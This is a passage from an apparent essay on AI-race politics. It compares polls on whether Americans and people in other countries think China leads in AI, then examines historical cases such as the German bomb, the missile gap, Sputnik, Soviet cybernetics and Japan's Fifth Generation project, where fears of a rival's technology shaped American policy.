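Part of the difference comes from the answer options. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) let respondents say the two countries were "about equally advanced". Public First's survey apparently didn't, since the three figures for Americans in Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* already add up to 100%.

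| Answer from Americans | Pew | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is ahead | 12% | 51% |
| China is ahead | 36% | 24% |
| They are about equal | 18% | – |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

The lack of a middle option, which makes some people who think the race is level pick a side, can't explain the whole gap. If everyone who told Pew the countries were equal had picked the United States instead, along with enough of the unsure to bring the unsure share down to Public First's 25%, the United States would have had 38%, still far below Public First's 51%. China would have kept its 36%. To get Public First's result, some of the people who told Pew that China was ahead would have had to say that the United States was.

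Chance doesn't explain the 39-point gap between the two results for the United States either. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, so it probably had around 1,200 Americans and a margin of about three points.

The samples may have included different kinds of people. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses (Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Public First seems to work differently. For another poll this year, it surveyed people anonymously online, then weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, region and social grade (Walkden, *New Polling for Google UK*, 2026). If it did the same in the United States, its sample may have included too many people who like technology, since they are easier to find online.

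Pew's results make it less convincing that the two polls disagree because Public First's sample had too many chatbot users, men or Republicans. Among Americans who use AI chatbots, 16% told Pew that the United States was ahead and 36% said China. Men and Republicans were also more likely than average to name the United States, but more of them still named China. A sample with too many people from these groups should therefore still have put China first. For the samples to explain the disagreement, they would have to differ in something other than chatbot use, gender or party.

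The questions themselves may also have affected the answers. Pew asked which country was more advanced in "developing" AI, while press accounts describe Public First's question as about "capability and innovation". "Innovation" might make someone think of Silicon Valley, while "more advanced" might bring Chinese robots to mind. Public First also asked people whose AI models they trusted and which ones they used. If those questions came first, its American respondents would already have been thinking about ChatGPT and Claude when they chose a country. This is a guess, but question order often matters when people don't have firm opinions.

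Many Americans probably don't have a firm opinion about who is ahead. A third told Pew that they weren't sure, and others may have had only a vague impression, which a slightly different question could change. The safest reading of the two polls is that between a quarter and a third of Americans will say China leads when asked, but neither figure measures how many are worried about it.

It is also hard to say whether the belief is growing. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, each person rated only one country, so its results can't be compared directly with Pew's. Both newer polls also came before the alarm over Kimi K3 in July.

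The 12% who told Pew that the United States was ahead were right, as measured by benchmarks. The 18% who said the countries were about equal were close, if a gap of a few months counts as equal. Some of the 36% who said China was ahead may have been thinking of things China does lead in, such as factory robots or research papers. Pew's question doesn't separate them from people who think China has the best AI models.

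### What people in other countries think

Outside the United States, Public First's results are much closer to Pew's US results. According to GZERO Media (2026), the firm polled eight advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam), but not China. Respondents put the United States ahead only in the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam, and put China ahead in the other 11 countries.

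Press accounts disagree about how strong this result was. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that "a clear majority" in each of the 11 countries thought China was ahead. The figures that Wilkins gives for four of them show that this is wrong:

| Country | United States ahead | China ahead | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% | 30% |
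| Canada | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| France | 27% | 40% | 33% |

In all four countries, more people said China was ahead than gave any other answer, but they were less than half of respondents. In Canada and France, they were four in ten. In some of the other seven countries, a majority may have chosen China. In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was ahead, which according to Chen was the lowest share in the poll, but the other 77% did not necessarily all choose China.

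People's answers may partly reflect which country they like. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, surveyed 36 countries for Pew between February and May, including 13 of Public First's 15. People in India and Japan, two of the four countries where more people thought the United States led in AI, liked the United States more than China. Pew's survey didn't cover the other two, Vietnam and the United States itself. In nine of the 11 countries that put China ahead, people liked China more. The exceptions were Brazil, where people liked the two about equally, and Poland, where they preferred the United States.

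This is a surprisingly close match, but it doesn't show which opinion comes first. People might admire China because its technology impresses them, or they might rate its technology highly because they are disillusioned with the United States. Canadian opinion makes the second explanation plausible. In 2023, 57% of Canadians had a favourable view of the United States and 14% had a favourable view of China. By 2026, 33% viewed the United States favourably and 44% viewed China favourably. AI is unlikely to have caused most of that change, which happened while President Trump was back in office and attitudes to the United States were worsening in many countries.

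If people who like China are more likely to say it leads, then many of those who think it leads aren't frightened by it. The claim that this belief speeds up the AI race depends on fear, which seems to be strongest where people think China is behind. In Japan, for example, only 11% of people have a favourable view of China, and it is one of the few countries where more people name the United States than China as the leader.

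People can also believe that China is ahead without wanting to rely on it. Public First calculated each country's "net trust" by subtracting the percentage of people who distrusted its AI models from the percentage who trusted them. Chen reported that Japan scored +22, the United States +16 and China −8. More than three-quarters of respondents thought it was important to keep their data in their own country. Many people outside the two leading countries who worry about foreign AI therefore want more independence from both, which is different from wanting to win a race against China.

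### Do people who think China leads care more about winning?

If a perceived Chinese lead makes people want to race, Americans who think China is ahead should care more about American leadership. Pew also asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Of all adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important.

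The groups that are most likely to think China leads turn out to care less about winning:

| Group | China is more advanced | The United States is more advanced | American leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 7% | 36% |
| Men | 31% | 18% | 50% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 43% | 9% | 34% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 30% | 17% | 54% |

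The claim could still be true even though these figures seem to count against it, because averages for large groups can hide how beliefs are related among the people within each group. Suppose that 46% of the women who think China leads care a lot about American leadership, compared with 29% of other women, and that the figures for men are 61% and 45%. These four numbers are invented, but they produce the totals that Pew found, 36% of women and 50% of men. In this example, both women and men care much more about winning if they think China leads, and women care less overall for some reason unrelated to China.

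Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. The same averages could arise if thinking that China leads made no difference to how much people care about American leadership, or made them care less. Pew asked both questions in the same survey, so it could settle this by publishing how much the people who think China leads care about American leadership.

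The group differences show that party and age matter more than thinking that China leads. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% think American leadership is extremely or very important, compared with 26% of people under 30. The gap between the parties is 20 points. Any effect of thinking that China leads is too weak to make women or Democrats keener on winning than men or Republicans.

Party loyalty might explain both Republican results. President Trump often says that the United States is ahead and must stay there, and his supporters may have adopted both views from him. In that case, Republicans might care less about the race under a Democratic president who talked about it less. A survey taken under only one president can't test this.

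Even a clear link in individuals' answers between thinking China is ahead and wanting to race would be hard to interpret. People who already care about beating China might read more news about Chinese AI and come to believe that it is ahead. People who follow the subject closely might also hold both opinions because the same commentator argued for both.

In an earlier survey, the research organisation RAND tried to find out why Americans care about leading in AI. In the spring of 2025, it asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% gave a 10 and 72% gave at least a 6. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, 38% gave a 10 and 72% gave at least a 6. RAND paid for the survey out of its own income and gifts from philanthropists.

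RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% are compatible. A 6 out of 10 is only just above the middle of the scale, so it probably means something like "somewhat important", and 77% of Pew's respondents chose that or a stronger answer. RAND's conclusion that Americans think winning the race should be "a top national priority" goes too far, because people can rate AI leadership highly and still rate healthcare, jobs and safety higher.

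In RAND's survey, people who said they knew more about AI applications thought American leadership was more important, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age. But they weren't noticeably more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND concluded that people want the United States to lead mainly because they see AI as an opportunity, and that their worry about China comes from their general view of China.

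If so, the rival's identity matters, as the claim about authoritarian states requires, but news about Chinese AI may not add much to people's existing worry. RAND didn't ask how people would feel about a French or Japanese lead, though, so its survey can't show how much of the concern is about authoritarian government. RAND also asked people to imagine China becoming the leader in the future, which made little sense to anyone who thought China was already the leader.

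### Safety rules or a lead over China

Respondents can say that winning is important without giving anything up, so some pollsters have asked voters to choose between winning and something else they might want, such as safety rules.

In the most recent example, the American polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even if this might give up the American lead to China (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Democrats and independents were more in favour than Republicans, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

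Change Research had found much the same when it surveyed 2,299 voters in March 2025. A majority wanted stricter rules at home even if the rules made American companies less competitive globally. Most also wanted to keep the American lead and slow down Chinese AI.

Swartz's article names no outside sponsor for these polls. It also leaves out the exact questions and the percentages for each choice, so the majority could be 51% or 75%. The difference matters a lot to a politician deciding whether it is safe to oppose regulation.

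An older poll is more detailed, but its questions were less balanced. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI, surveyed 1,040 people. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Most people presumably want to prevent that, so the result can't show how many would accept a slower pace for its own sake.

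The institute's other main question mentioned China. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and strict testing. Another 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. But the cautious option would also stop China from building powerful AI, so someone who was very afraid of a Chinese lead could choose it without giving anything up. Change Research's question is a better test because it includes the warning that the United States might lose the lead because of the rules.

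These polls make it unlikely that American voters are demanding fewer precautions because of China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found a preference for safety over innovation in seven countries. Pollsters using different methods agree, which is more convincing than any single percentage.

None of these results shows whether believing that China is ahead weakens support for safety rules. A majority could support the rules while the minority who fear China most oppose them. Change Research could check this by asking voters who they think is ahead before asking them to choose.

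Believing that China is ahead might make people more willing to accept strict rules, the opposite of what critics of the race narrative expect. Change Research asked voters whether they would risk losing the American lead. Someone who thinks China is already ahead has no lead to lose, and so may see less downside in stricter rules. Pew found that Democrats are more likely to think China leads, and Change Research found that they are more likely to want regulation, which would fit this explanation. But this comparison between groups has the same weakness as the others, and Democrats tend to favour regulation of many industries anyway.

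People who favor strict AI rules in surveys may still choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration. Politicians can then ignore that preference without losing many votes, while a company that strongly opposes one rule may spend heavily to defeat it.

### What experts and officials believe

Public opinion matters to the claim only if it changes the behaviour of the people who set AI policy or run AI companies. Those people often argue against what voters say they want. According to Swartz, President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have warned that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead. If they believe this, opinion polls are probably not the reason.

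Experts who advise governments may also see the race differently from the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares experts with the public on AI's effects on jobs, the economy and healthcare. A similar comparison on who leads would be useful. Experts' public statements are a poor substitute because they don't come from a representative sample, and the experts who say something surprising get the most attention. Ryan Fedasiuk and Dan Wang, for example, disagree about whether China has caught up, but two opinions aren't enough to tell which view is more common among the people who brief ministers.

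A survey of officials would need to ask who they think is ahead and how sure they are. In the formal models, a government that thinks the race is level takes more risks than one that is confident of a large lead. An official who thinks the United States is two weeks ahead would give the same answer to Pew's question as one who thinks it is two years ahead, even though they might want very different policies.

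On 23 July, the day Pew published a survey in which more than a third of Americans said China was ahead in AI, President Trump said, "We're leading China. We want to keep it that way" (Seth and Quaggin, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). He also said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win. Period", so his stated reason for racing was how much the winner would gain. He didn't need to think China was ahead to want to go faster, though a president also has political reasons to say his own country is winning.

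## Historical cases in which a rival's technology was feared

Twice in the last century, the American government raced against an authoritarian rival, learned that the rival was far behind, and kept going. These cases are the closest we have to a test of whether American leaders would slow down if they learned that China had fallen years behind in AI. They aren't proper experiments, because much else was changing at the same time, but historians can now compare what leaders believed with what was true and see what they did after learning the truth.

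### The German atomic bomb

The scientists who pushed for an American atomic bomb did so mostly because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. They had good reasons. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. It had also stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Albert Einstein mentioned the halted sales in an August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write.

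Fear of a German bomb did not by itself prompt much American work on one. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with $6,000 for experiments. Nobody knew whether a bomb was practical, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Spending rose sharply only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb would work. By 1944 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, was using 0.4% of the country's economic output. The fear of a German bomb seems to have mattered much more once the Americans thought they could build one themselves.

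By then Germany had already decided against a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler made that decision in June 1942 because his armaments minister and physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Bulletin article calls the American effort a mistaken sprint, but says the scientists were right to start it given how little they knew in 1942.

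In November 1944, the Americans learned that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, had captured the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later recalled telling an army officer that the United States would now not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

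Work on the bomb continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter, but almost nobody else left. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Szilard changed his mind, and in July 1945 about 70 scientists signed his petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. But the scientists who had most feared Germany did not decide what to do with the bomb.

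Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". (Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote this to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had died two years earlier.) He was probably telling the truth about himself, but the British report and the war with Japan would still have given the United States reasons to build a bomb.

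In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case in which racing took priority over caution. In their account, Teller privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The project's scientists concluded that the danger was improbable, but some remained worried until after the first test.

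There is only weak evidence that fear of Germany made the Manhattan Project's scientists reckless about the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated the risk before they tested anything. Arthur Compton, who directed much of the early research, later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a real risk of ending humanity. That may have been easy to write after the war, but it suggests that even the fear of Germany had a limit. Germany had also surrendered ten weeks before the project tested its first bomb in July 1945, so a German bomb can't have been the reason for going ahead despite any remaining doubts.

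### The bomber gap and Sputnik

In 1955, American intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). The forecast relied heavily on mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do what you would do in its place. The United States had a large bomber force, so analysts expected the Soviet Union to want one too, even though the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing. Congress gave the Air Force more money for bombers than President Eisenhower had asked for.

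CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) estimate that the Soviet Union had about 150 heavy bombers in mid-1961, less than a fifth of the number forecast for 1960. But the lower figure brought little relief. According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird published by the CIA, American officials were still learning that the bomber threat was exaggerated when they realised that the Soviet Union was putting its main effort into missiles.

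Sputnik was different because the Soviet Union really was first. In August 1957 it announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Each country knew the other was working on a satellite, but Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think American officials underestimated Soviet progress.

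The United States responded to Sputnik on a large scale. Bird and Bird list new science and engineering studies, financial help for college students, and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which later funded much of the early research on AI and computer networks, also came out of what *Wizards Bureaucrats Warriors Hackers Writing the History of the Internet* calls the "post-Sputnik panic".

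Some of the American response to Sputnik was hasty. In December 1957 the United States tried to launch its own satellite on the first complete Vanguard rocket, which had been planned as a test vehicle. The rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras. A different rocket put an American satellite into orbit the next month. Other decisions were good ones that the country might have made anyway, but more slowly. For example, paying for more students to study physics seems unlikely to have made the world less safe.

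The Soviet lead in space was real, but Americans drew the wrong conclusion from it. After Sputnik, they assumed that hundreds of Soviet missiles would soon follow. The SS-6, the rocket that launched the satellite, was powerful and reliable but made a poor weapon. Its very cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and it needed so much ground equipment that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational site.

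### The missile gap

By early 1960 most American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have at least 140 ICBM launchers within 18 months. It had four. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* includes a declassified history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, who compared the forecasts that the agencies approved in February 1960 with the numbers that later analysis found:

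| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

These forecasts were already lower than earlier ones. In late 1957 the Air Force had predicted 500 Soviet missiles by 1960 and the CIA had predicted 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

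The analysts had very little evidence. They could detect Soviet test flights, and they assumed that continued testing of the SS-6 meant the Soviet Union planned to deploy it widely. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 tests by August 1959, but there had been only 25. That month the panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, though it still thought the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

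Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, worked out from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need numerous factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, which would be very hard to hide. Nobody had seen construction on that scale. A working group then went through about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam.

Air Force intelligence officers saw the same lack of evidence but thought that U-2 spy planes had missed the missiles. This was hard to disprove because the planes had photographed only part of a vast country. The officers took each empty site to mean that the missiles must be somewhere else.

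Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. He boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun. That June, Inlow and a colleague at the CIA accepted the mass-production claim as fact. According to the Arms Control Association, when Khrushchev's son asked why he was exaggerating, he answered that the number of missiles didn't matter much and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

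Politicians then made the missile gap look larger by comparing the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build. Until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress estimates of what the Soviet Union could build, and Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy used this comparison to warn that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. When his successor, Thomas Gates, switched to estimating what the Soviet Union would probably build, the gap nearly disappeared.

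Senators were suspicious of the change. At a hearing that month, Lyndon Johnson said he wanted to find out why the "yardstick" had changed, and CIA director Allen Dulles faced hours of hostile questions. Johnson and fellow Democrat John F. Kennedy both wanted to be president, and Kennedy made the gap one of the main themes of his campaign. In *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Reeves quotes Kennedy's most powerful line: "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival."

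According to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, Eisenhower could not rebut claims of a missile gap because revealing what the U-2 had photographed would also have revealed the flights. He was right to doubt the gap, but the declassified history suggests that he had less proof than this implies. The U-2 photographs did not settle how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed, so he could not have shown that the gap was false. In May 1960, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph the most important suspected sites.

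### Why everyone guessed too high

In *Assessing Capabilities in International Politics* (2009), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon calls the missile gap a case of "biased overestimation". Bird and Bird point out that every agency's estimate was too high, whereas unbiased guesses from poor evidence should sometimes be too low.

Self-interest explains part of the pattern. In 1960 the Air Force, which would get most of the money for American ICBMs, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 of them on launchers in mid-1961. The CIA estimated 150. The Army and Navy, which had to compete with the Air Force for money, estimated 50. Bird and Bird are not surprised that the service with the most to gain made the largest exaggerations.

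But the Army and Navy had no reason to inflate the Soviet missile threat, and their estimate was still 12 times too high. Self-interest can explain why the agencies disagreed, but not why all their estimates were too high. They all assumed the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM in large numbers, when it had decided to wait for a smaller and better one. This is close to the mirror-imaging that produced the bomber gap. Sputnik had also surprised them, and analysts who have just been embarrassed by guessing too low will probably guess higher next time.

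Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's Secretary of Defense in January 1961, thought that the Air Force had misread thin evidence. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview recorded years later, he insisted that it had acted in good faith. People can sincerely believe a claim and also benefit from it, so it is hard to tell who believes that China is ahead in AI and who only says so.

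### What happened after the correction

McNamara made closing the missile gap his first task, but within about four weeks he decided that the United States was ahead. He remembered it having around 6,000 strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union around 300. He told reporters this at a meeting he thought was private, and they rushed out to publish it. Some Republicans demanded, perhaps jokingly, that the election be held again.

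McNamara was right about the overall balance, but the intelligence agencies had not yet agreed on the number of missiles. In May 1961 the CIA still believed that the Soviet Union would have 50 to 100 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of the year. Over the next few months, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. New satellites photographed far more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had, and the pictures showed that many of the suspected sites had no missiles.

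In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961). The Air Force dissented again, though it had cut its own figure from at least 120 in June to about 50. The agencies also predicted that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963. It had 91, so the agencies' forecasts had become quite good two years after the worst of the panic.

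Many people now cite simpler numbers. The Bulletin article quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, as recalling that the 1961 estimate counted four Soviet ICBMs against about 40 American ones, and Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same figures. Four matches the later count in Parkinson and Potter's history, but the published text of the September estimate gives only a range of 10 to 25. The United States was well ahead on either figure, though its leaders were less certain at the time than the ten-to-one ratio suggests.

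The United States kept building missiles anyway. That autumn, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended buying more long-range missiles and aircraft for 1963 to 1967. By the time of McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers in underground silos and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines, though Eisenhower had once thought that 20 to 40 ICBMs would be enough.

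McNamara's explanation had little to do with the gap. He thought missiles were better than bombers because they were faster and nobody had a defence against them. Minuteman and Polaris were also much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than earlier missiles, which made it less tempting for either side to fire first. On this view, the United States would have replaced its older weapons with safer ones even without Khrushchev's boasts.

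That explains why the United States bought missiles, but not why it bought so many. In the 1967 speech, McNamara said that planners had to assume the worst plausible case. He also admitted that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. People in charge of a build-up have rarely said what they would have done had they known more. But McNamara meant uncertainty about how many missiles the Soviet Union would build later, which the 1961 correction had not removed.

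Politics also made it hard to stop the missile build-up. A writer in The New York Review of Books argued that political pressure had forced McNamara to go along with the "missile gap" against his better judgement. After the gap had disappeared, according to Reeves, Kennedy said that he would do whatever it took "to protect our lead". The reason for the missiles had changed from catching up to staying ahead, and the programme carried on. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Lyndon Johnson's budget director, Kermit Gordon, discussed a military budget with no further build-up in strategic forces, and treated getting Congress and the public to accept it as a problem in itself.

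Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as evidence for their formal model of technology races. They argue that the United States chose a risky strategy because it thought it was behind, while Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and took their time. The claim about the United States is reasonable. The claim about the Soviet Union doesn't fit the declassified record well, because the Soviet Union was behind in deployed missiles and waited mainly because its first ICBM was a bad weapon. Their only evidence of risk is the number of missiles the United States built, and they don't show that fear of a Soviet lead made American engineers skip safety work.

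The real Soviet build-up came later. A 1968 broadcast reproduced in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016) reported that the Soviet Union had more than doubled its land-based ICBMs in a year, to over 700. The American build-up may have helped cause this increase, as Jervis's account of the security dilemma would predict. But the agencies had already concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and the Soviet Union's humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave its leaders another reason to build.

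### Soviet cybernetics

In the early 1960s, some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would use computers to run its whole economy and overtake the West. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes this episode in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). Cybernetics, founded by the American Norbert Wiener, is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Soviet newspapers at first attacked it as a "pseudo-science", but after Stalin's death Soviet scientists took it up enthusiastically, and in 1961 the Communist Party added it to its official programme.

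American alarm about Soviet cybernetics was based heavily on what Soviet scientists wrote. They proposed a national network of computer centres that would collect economic data and work out the best plan for every factory. The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat, and its analysts mistook the scientists' hopes for government policy. John Ford, who led the work, was briefing Robert Kennedy and other senior officials in October 1962 when news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba. During that crisis, the president's adviser Arthur Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy that if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished".

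This fear was an early form of the authoritarian advantage thesis. The officials reasoned that the Soviet government could computerise everything at once because it controlled the economy, while Americans would have to leave it to separate companies. An Air Force commander later warned of a world run from an "authoritarian, centralized, cybernated" command centre in Moscow.

Central control stopped the project. Soviet officials saw that computers might take over their decisions, so they delayed the reform with repeated reviews until it was abandoned. The economists also asked the Ministry of Defence to share the network it was building. The ministry, which already had all the money it wanted, replied, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." In 1964 the CIA believed that architects were designing a headquarters for the national system in Moscow, but the institute responsible did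 not get its first computer until 1967 and had to put it in a local high school.

President Kennedy asked for a second opinion. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gathered a panel that included the economist Kenneth Arrow and worked with the AI researcher Herbert Simon. Arrow thought the Soviet planning effort amounted to no more than what American companies were already doing. Simon later said the panel had been tempted to call the threat real, because AI research would then have had all the money it could use. Instead, the panel reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story".

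The United States did not respond with a crash programme in cybernetics, but the scare continued because the panel stopped meeting after Kennedy's assassination while the CIA kept issuing warnings. In 1966 CIA analysts counted 350 Soviet computer centres that might become part of a national network, although most of them had only one computer, which was not connected to any others.

American AI research received much more money from 1963, mostly through ARPA, and Gerovitch thinks the scare helped draw officials' attention to how people and machines could work together. But the scare probably did not cause the spending, because J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA office, had set out his ideas in 1960, before the alarm reached the White House. The scare may have hurt some researchers, because it made cybernetics sound communist, which made the government less willing to fund work under that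 name.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Twenty years later, Americans had a similar scare about Japan, a democracy. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would use many processors at once to reason with large stores of knowledge. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take over the world's computer industry and called for a national response from the United States.

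Nobody had yet built a fifth generation computer, so the evidence for this was mostly Japan's own plan, along with its record in other industries. Japanese companies had already beaten American ones in televisions and were overtaking them in memory chips. As with Sputnik and missiles, real success in one field made people believe the rival led in another.

In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade. It aimed to produce a self-driving military vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. American computer companies set up a joint research organisation, and in 1984 Congress loosened competition law to make such cooperation easier. Britain also began a programme.

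It is unclear how much of this happened because of Japan. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe DARPA officials who already wanted a large computing programme and found that the Japanese project helped them win support for it in Congress. That would make Japan partly an excuse, but the excuse could work only if Congress believed it, and Congress did provide the money.

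Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of American computer scientists, warned that the initiative would lead the military to depend on AI for decisions made too fast for people to check, and that nobody could make such systems reliable enough. The initiative went ahead, but this is weak evidence that fear of Japan overrode the safety concern, because the Pentagon wanted these systems for a possible war with the Soviet Union and would probably have ignored the objection anyway.

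Japan's project ended in the 1990s without much commercial success, because ordinary computers had improved faster than its specialised ones. DARPA had already cut back the AI work in its Strategic Computing programme in the late 1980s, mainly because the research was not delivering what officials had promised, and moved towards faster general-purpose computers. The Japanese threat faded at about the same time, but relief about Japan explains the cuts less well.

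Japan's case shows that a rival doesn't have to be authoritarian to cause alarm. Japan was a democracy and an ally that hosted American troops, yet fear of its technology helped secure a billion dollars in funding for AI. If the same is true today, much of the reaction to Chinese AI would persist under a democratic Chinese government.

This fear was different, however, because Americans worried that Japan would take their jobs and markets, not that it would conquer them. Enmity, as the formal models use the term, was low. The United States responded with research money, tariffs and changes to competition law, and Strategic Computing was tiny compared with the missile programme. Perhaps a rival's form of government has little effect on whether people feel alarmed but a large effect on how far they will go in response. One case can't establish this, especially since missiles cost far more than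 computer research whoever the enemy is.

### When corrections come too late

Beliefs about rivals may have mattered most at the beginning of these programs, which would explain why correcting them in 1944 and 1961 changed so little. Once a government has hired the workers, built the factories and promised the results, many people have reasons to continue that have nothing to do with the rival. By the time Alsos reached Strasbourg, the Manhattan Project had spent most of its money and was months from a working bomb.

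The cybernetics scare fits this explanation. Wiesner's panel looked into the Soviet threat before the United States had a large programme to counter it, so the government had no such programme to cancel and almost nobody to disappoint. If the timing made the difference, accurate information about Chinese AI would be most useful before a government commits itself to a crash programme. But a simpler explanation may be that cybernetics was a vague threat that never became an election issue, and Kennedy might have lost interest whatever the panel reported.

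The first Soviet atomic bomb shows how leaders react when they learn that they have underestimated a rival. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. About three weeks later, before everyone in the agency had heard about the test, CIA analysts issued a report that repeated the 1953 date.

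Five months after the test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and within weeks it became an urgent programme. American leaders thus sped up when they learned that a rival was further ahead than they had thought, but did not slow down when they learned that one was further behind. If this is a general tendency, mistakes in both directions would make a race faster over time, even if overestimates of rivals were no more common than underestimates.

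### Rivals who were underestimated

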